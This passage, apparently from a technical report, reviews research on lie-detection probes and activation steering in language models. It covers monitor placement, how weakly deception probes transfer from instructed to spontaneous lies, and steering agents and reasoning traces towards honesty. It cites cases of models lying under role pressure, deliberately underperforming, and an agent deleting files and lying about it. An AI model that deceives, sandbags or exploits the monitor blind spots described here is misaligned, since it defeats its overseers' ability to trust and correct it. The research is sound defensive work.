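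This result suggests that the large gains from better pooling on Gemini's long prompts may not carry over to lies in ordinary chats. It doesn't show that pooling is unimportant, because the study varied the range of tokens but not the pooling rule, and its test replies were not especially long. The share of variance a factor explains also depends on how widely the researchers varied it.

Other results from the same study explain why. The standard probe, trained on activations from a model told to be honest or deceptive, had an AUROC of 0.984 when the prompt explicitly told Gemma to lie. It scored 0.374 when the model lied under pressure from a role, such as company spokesperson, and 0.518 when the model deliberately underperformed. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. These figures may be inflated because the probes could exploit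 quirks of each dataset, but they show that the activations contained plenty of information that separated the classes, and that the standard probe's direction missed it.

In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. Asked whether Boeing knew about software problems before the crashes of its 737 MAX, it answers truthfully, but the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to a mismatch between the answer and the role. No pooling rule could correct this error, because the token scores themselves are wrong.

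Prompts written for a particular kind of lie helped somewhat, and the best raised the AUROC for lies under pressure from 0.374 to 0.697. However, the researchers picked the best probe using the test results, so someone who had to choose a probe in advance would do worse on average.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compares probes at a fixed token position. After each reply, it adds the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No", then reads the final token. In one of its datasets, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B either denies or doesn't deny having hazardous knowledge. At about two thirds of the model's depth, a probe trained on other kinds of lies had an AUROC of 0.12 at that token, which means it usually ranked deceptive answers as less deceptive than honest ones. A probe trained on part of the dataset itself scored 0.95 at the same token and layer. Most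 of the probes that instead averaged over the reply scored between 0.12 and 0.19. Changing the training data therefore improved detection much more than changing the token position or pooling rule.

Fine-tuned detectors can also transfer weakly to new kinds of lies. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., 2026) trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. These detectors can attend to every token, so the choice of which tokens to read and how to combine them should not limit them much. Their AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies they were trained on but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Unreliable labels may partly explain the weak transfer, since about a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them.

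Probes trained on instructed lies can sometimes detect spontaneous deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* found good transfer in one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model. Model size may also matter. On a set of role-playing scenarios, none of Bajwa and Poesio's probes on an 8-billion-parameter model exceeded an AUROC of 0.706, while the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached 0.964 on a 70-billion-parameter model. Most probes on the same small model scored above 0.95 on another test, where the system prompt alone determined whether an answer was deceptive, as in the training data. A high score on instructed lies is therefore poor evidence that a monitor will catch spontaneous ones.

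Someone building a monitor on a limited budget should probably collect examples from the setting where it will be used before refining the pooling rule. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 such examples noticeably improved their probes.

### Matching the placement to the purpose

| Purpose | Tokens to read | Pooling | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block harmful requests | All prompt tokens | Rolling windows, then maximum | None after the prompt ends | Blind to anything the prompt doesn't settle |
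| Detect a known kind of trigger | Last prompt token | None | None after the prompt ends | May depend on how the trigger got there |
| Interrupt a harmful reply | Every reply token | Moving average | A few tokens | Many false alarms without a second stage |
| Check factual answers | Answer tokens, or sentence ends | Maximum over answers | Up to a sentence | Something has to locate the answers |
| Review an agent's run | Every token the agent wrote | Maximum or top-k, with a threshold for each length | Until the run ends | False alarms grow with length |
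| Sort training data | Last content token | None | Unimportant | Needs training examples from the same source |

The probe adds almost no computation in any of these uses. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The added computation comes mainly from the second stage, and the amount depends largely on what share of traffic the probe sends there. Sentence-level checks also add a delay, because the user has to wait for each sentence to finish before seeing any of it.

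For agents, a monitor's delay matters most just before an action. A review at the end of a run can reveal that an agent deleted the wrong files and lied about it, but it can't restore them. A monitor meant to prevent such damage should pool the tokens written since the last tool call and deliver its score before the next call runs. The text between calls is also much shorter than a whole run, so each check includes fewer noise scores that could obscure the signal.

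## At which tokens should steering be applied, and for how long?

A monitor can stop a reply or send it for review. Steering changes the reply while the model writes it, and the builder has to choose a strength for every token:

h′(t) = h(t) + α(t)v

Early methods mostly kept α constant. Contrastive activation addition (Rimsky et al., 2023) computes v as the mean difference in activations between the two answers in hundreds of multiple-choice pairs, where one answer shows a behaviour such as sycophancy and the other doesn't. According to Bajwa and Poesio, the method steered seven behaviours in Llama 2 chat models but made the text worse at high strengths. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara et al., 2026) lists it among the methods that steer every generated token with equal strength. Conditional activation steering (Lee et al., 2024) adds the vector only when the model's current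 activation meets a condition.

### What an edited token leaves behind

Steering at one token can still affect the reply after the steering stops. It changes the keys and values that higher layers store for that token, and it can change the next word, which then stays in the context for the rest of the reply.

In the 25-token example from the start of the report, where the prompt ends at position 17, the main schedules work out like this:

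| Schedule | Steered positions | What later tokens inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1–17 | Edited cache entries for the whole prompt, and perhaps a different first word |
| One anchor token | 17 | One edited entry, and perhaps a different first word |
| Every reply token | 18 onwards | One more edited entry per token, on top of the direct push |
| Fading strength | 17 onwards, ever more weakly | Strongly edited early entries, nearly normal later ones |
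| Switched on by a detector | From the alarm onwards | Edited entries from then on, while the earlier text and cache stay as they were |

Steering only the reply tokens, starting at position 18, cannot change the reply's first word, because the model has already chosen it. This is a serious limitation for refusals, since Qi and colleagues found that two opening words were enough to prevent most harmful replies in base models.

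### How a constant push builds up

Eshraghi and colleagues use a linear model of how steering adds up. Let d(t) be how far steering has shifted the activation at token t towards the desired behaviour, and let m(t) be 1 at steered tokens and 0 elsewhere. Leaving out the unsteered baseline and random noise,

d(t+1) = φ·d(t) + g·m(t)

where φ is the share of the shift that carries over to the next token and g is what one push adds. Steering n tokens in a row gives

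d = g(1 + φ + φ² + … + φⁿ⁻¹) = g(1 − φⁿ)/(1 − φ)

With φ = 0.9 and g = 0.3, values chosen only for illustration, the shift is 0.3 after one token, 1.95 after ten and close to its limit of 3 after fifty. A steering strength that shifts the activations only slightly at the start of a reply can therefore shift them about ten times as far later.

The cost shows up as less fluent text. Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity while it answered ordinary instructions, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text harder to predict. They kept the vector and the strength the same and changed only which tokens they steered:

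| Share of tokens steered | Random tokens | Least aligned tokens | Least aligned, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| 20% | 25.6 | 23.1 | 22.8 |
| 50% | 30.2 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| 80% | 39.9 | 27.8 | 26.5 |
| All | 41.2 | 41.2 | 41.2 |

The "least aligned" tokens are those whose activations lie furthest from the desired behaviour along v. The version with memory also considers recent tokens, so it steers more during a sustained drift than during a brief dip. Leaving the best-aligned fifth of tokens unsteered avoids most of the damage, while leaving a random fifth unsteered avoids almost none. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from steering tokens that are already well aligned. All these runs also used damage-limiting corrections, such as a repetition penalty, so steering without them could do more damage.

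As more tokens are steered, the behavioural effect levels off sooner than the damage does. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) steered randomly chosen tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity achieved by steering all of them, although the linear model predicts only half the shift in the activations. The choice of tokens matters more when very few are steered. In that case, the later study, which covered toxicity and two emotions, found that steering the least aligned tokens had two to three times the effect of steering random ones.

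*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar rule that also varies the steering strength. The rule leaves a token unchanged if its projection onto v is above a boundary, and otherwise steers it in proportion to how far the projection is below that boundary.

All of these rules rely on a reading taken along the same direction they steer. Earlier steering can therefore raise the reading and switch the steering off even if the text hasn't improved. Both studies by Eshraghi and colleagues used a separate classifier to score toxicity, so their results don't depend on that reading, but a deployed system would need a similar outside check.

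### Can one push be enough?

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, started steering OLMo 3 7B at the last prompt token and stopped after one token, after five, or later. They measured safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and general ability on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For each duration, they picked the steering strength that gave the most safety while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered MMLU-Pro score. Brief steering kept most of the safety gained by steering every token. Steering for longer added a little more safety but lowered general ability further.

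In the linear model above, a single push of 0.3 would shrink to about 0.002 within fifty tokens, so something that doesn't fade must carry the effect. For refusals, the generated text is the obvious candidate. In one example, the steered model opened with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. But short steering also affected whether a model put its final answer in a box or in plain text after a stretch of reasoning. The edited cache entry may have contributed to that effect, unless the reasoning itself mentioned the format. Zhu and Zhu say that their experiments can't separate the effect of the text from that of the edited cache. One test would be to stop steering, recompute the cache from the text written so far, and let the model continue. If the behaviour persisted, the text alone would be enough to carry it.

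Steering a model once doesn't always have a lasting effect. In Kazei's experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, it produced refusal-like openings in answers to harmless questions, but most never became real refusals, perhaps because nothing in the questions sustained the refusal.

A shorter push usually has to be stronger. Suppose that steering many positions at strength λ is to be replaced by steering one of them at strength β. Zhu and Zhu show that the output of an attention head stays about the same if

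β = λ × (attention to all the steered positions) / (attention to the one position)

If 128 positions steered at 0.1 attract equal attention, β is 128 × 0.1 = 12.8. Of the strengths tested, the predicted one gave the closest match on average. However, the match covers only what attention retrieves, and a perfect match might bring back the damage caused by steering everywhere. Eshraghi and colleagues likewise found that the best strength rose as they steered fewer tokens.

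A fading strength is a compromise, although in practice it can come close to a single push. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used

α(t) = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

where t counts generated tokens from zero. With ω = 1 and k = 3, an initial strength of 600 falls to 75 at the next token and to about 1 after seven. Some 83% of the total push then falls on the first token, leaving out Xie's rescaling of the activations. Xie introduced the schedule because constant steering on maths problems could make a model repeat a single word.

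Zhu and Zhu compared brief steering, steering that fades linearly or exponentially, and two methods that adapt the steering strength as the model writes, all on OLMo 3 7B. Several of these gave more control in some tasks, but none consistently improved both control and the model's ability.

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) report the largest differences in how much steering harms a model's other abilities. They trained vectors to make a model bring up an unrelated concept in its answers, which is not a safety task. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B solved 97.0% of a set of arithmetic problems. It solved 78.2% with a vector applied to four prompt tokens, and 6.6% with a vector applied to every token of the prompt and reply. Some loss is unavoidable, since asking for the concept in the prompt instead of steering also lowered the score, to 93.4%.

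These prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, so the four edited entries competed with many others for attention. In the two smaller Gemma models, the four-token vector did worse than full steering on a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency (0.36 against 0.66 out of 2 in Gemma 2 2B). In Qwen it did better, at 1.04 against 0.75. A few edited tokens may therefore be enough in a large model even when the prompt is long, but a builder should test this at the prompt lengths users send.

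### Steering only the agents that raise an alarm

Li and colleagues used their deception detector to decide which of their Qwen3-14B agents to steer. For each layer, the steering vector was the mean activation of honest training runs minus that of deceptive ones. They computed this difference separately for each of the five kinds of task and averaged the results, so that the more common kinds would not dominate. When the detector predicted that a run would become deceptive, they added twice each layer's vector (α = 2.0) to that layer's activation at the latest token as the agent continued writing, and left everything before the detection unchanged.

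The detector flagged 264 of the 500 test runs:

| Outcome without steering | Flagged runs | Honest when steered | Deceptive when steered | Invalid when steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 216 | 121 (56.0%) | 88 (40.7%) | 7 (3.2%) |
| Honest | 48 | 35 (72.9%) | 13 (27.1%) | 0 |

Across all 500 runs, the share of honest outcomes rose from 50.0% to 71.6%.

Steering towards honesty turned 13 honest runs (27%) deceptive, so some of the changes may have come from disturbing the model rather than from the direction itself. The agents always picked the most likely token, so any disturbance can send a run down a different path. If disturbance alone turned deceptive runs honest at the same 27% rate, it would account for about 58 of the 121 that became honest. Steering the same runs with a random vector of equal length would measure this effect. The direction probably contributes something,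 since deceptive runs turned honest at twice the rate that honest runs turned deceptive.

Other features of the design make it hard to generalize the result to real use. Li and colleagues chose α = 2.0 because it gave the most honest outcomes, apparently on the same runs used for testing. At 2.5, deception fell further but more runs became invalid. Steering was applied at every layer and its effects add up, so activations in the top layers shift much further than the value of α suggests. Every task contained an obstacle, so the experiment couldn't show whether a steered agent would also report failures that hadn't happened.

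### Intervening where deception becomes likely

Merrill and Srivastava intervened on a much narrower span, the sentence where a reasoning trace commits to deception. They paired this sentence with an honest one that the model had also produced as a continuation of the same text. Then they patched a few attention heads, replacing their activations throughout the deceptive sentence with those from the honest one, and measured how much probability the model still gave to the deceptive sentence.

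To find the heads, they estimated the effect of patching each one and chose the smallest set that at least halved the geometric mean probability per token. They did this only on the card game Bluff, then tested the same heads on new Bluff traces and on the other four games. They selected 8 heads in R1-Llama, 32 in R1-Qwen, 64 in the 14-billion-parameter R1-Qwen and 128 in GPT-OSS-20B, or between 0.8% and 8.3% of each model's heads. Patching these heads cut the probability per token by 45.5% to 75.4% in Bluff and by 30.7% to 77.3% in the other games. Patching random sets of the same size typically cut it by less than 15%, though by about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. Activations from unrelated deceptive sentences also reduced it less than those from the honest alternative.

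Halving the probability of each token in a 20-token sentence makes that exact sentence about a million times less likely, but the model could still deceive using different wording. The honest activations also encode the wording of the honest sentence, which may make any other wording less likely. Activations from honest sentences in unrelated traces would have been a useful further control.

In a second experiment, Merrill and Srivastava measured behaviour directly. They computed an honest-minus-deceptive direction for the selected heads in R1-Qwen. For each game, they started from ten partial traces that usually led to deception, each cut just before the commitment sentence, and steered the next 50 tokens with α = 2. Deception fell in all five games, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average.

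The paper calls this a lower bound, because the model could commit to deception again once the steering stopped. The model's sentences average about 14.5 words, so 50 tokens cover only two or three. This would explain the contrast with one-token steering for refusal, since a refusal tends to continue once it has begun, whereas a model can reconsider during a chain of reasoning. Steering the same traces for 200 or 500 tokens would show whether duration was the limit.

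A deployed agent's commitment points would not be labelled. Classifiers for detecting them are weak and need to read the commitment sentence first, by which time the text already makes deception more likely.

### The best place to read may be the wrong place to push

A signal is often clearest after the point where steering could have helped. For example, truthfulness is easiest to read at the answer itself, but steering there can affect only what comes next, such as whether the model corrects itself.

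The same problem arises between layers. Bajwa and Poesio searched the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B separately for the best layer to detect a behaviour and the best block of five layers to steer it:

| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Best layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

A plausible reason is that a probe can detect a conclusion only after the model has reached it, while steering has to happen early enough for later layers to act on it. The best directions for detection and steering also differed. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression gave the best detector and a difference of means gave the best steering vector. For sycophancy, a difference of means gave the best detector and an attention probe gave the best steering vector.

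However, Bajwa and Poesio chose the steering layers by how much steering changed the model's yes-or-no judgement of a finished transcript. When the model wrote its own replies, the same steering mostly had little effect on how deceptive or sycophantic the replies were. The study also tested only whether steering could induce a behaviour, and the best layers for suppressing it may be different.

A detector can also succeed by using a signal that the model itself doesn't use, and steering with that signal changes nothing. Two directions that both predict refusal can also have different effects when used for steering, as Zhao and colleagues found for harmfulness and refusal. Making a model recognise harmful requests more often requires the harmfulness direction, even if the refusal direction predicts refusals better.

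### Can one vector serve the whole sequence?

If a signal changes direction along the sequence, a fixed vector gradually loses its aim. Suppose the direction that matters has turned by an angle θ since the position where v was measured. Only α·cos θ of the push then acts along the new direction. Restoring the full effect takes a strength of α/cos θ, which also produces a sideways push of α·tan θ:

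| Angle | Strength needed | Sideways push |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.0α | 0 |
| 45° | 1.4α | 1.0α |
| 60° | 2.0α | 1.7α |
| 80° | 5.8α | 5.7α |

A steering vector more than 90° from the intended direction pushes partly against it. Lampinen and colleagues found that a truth probe's readings on a conversation's topic could reverse as the conversation went on. If the probe's direction also influences the model's answers, steering constantly towards "true" could start to favour false answers.

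Steering may still be less sensitive than probing to changes in how a signal is encoded from token to token. The model applies the same weights at every position, so later layers may respond to a vector even where the model would not have produced the signal itself. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from a single position, but it worked when they added it at every position. Kazei's three refusal directions had similar effects despite the wide angles between them. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats an ordinary prompt as a form of steering whose strength varies by token, which suggests adjusting the strength α(t) before giving up on a single vector v.

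By contrast, Bao and colleagues found that steering vectors for the whole sequence and those for a few prompt tokens work through different mechanisms, and that the best direction differs between them. A builder therefore can't simply apply a vector made for constant steering to the prompt alone. Zhu and Zhu did get good results from ordinary difference-of-means vectors at a single token, but they retuned the strength for each duration.

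Even at one position, the same vector works better on some prompts than on others. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. Each prompt has its own ideal direction, from the current activation to one that expresses the desired concept fluently. A shared vector differs from that direction, and because concepts overlap in the activations, the difference can either help or hinder steering. They argue that the size of the difference can be predicted, but not its effect. Fitting a separate vector at each anchor token could correct for changes in a concept's direction across tokens, but not for this variation between prompts.
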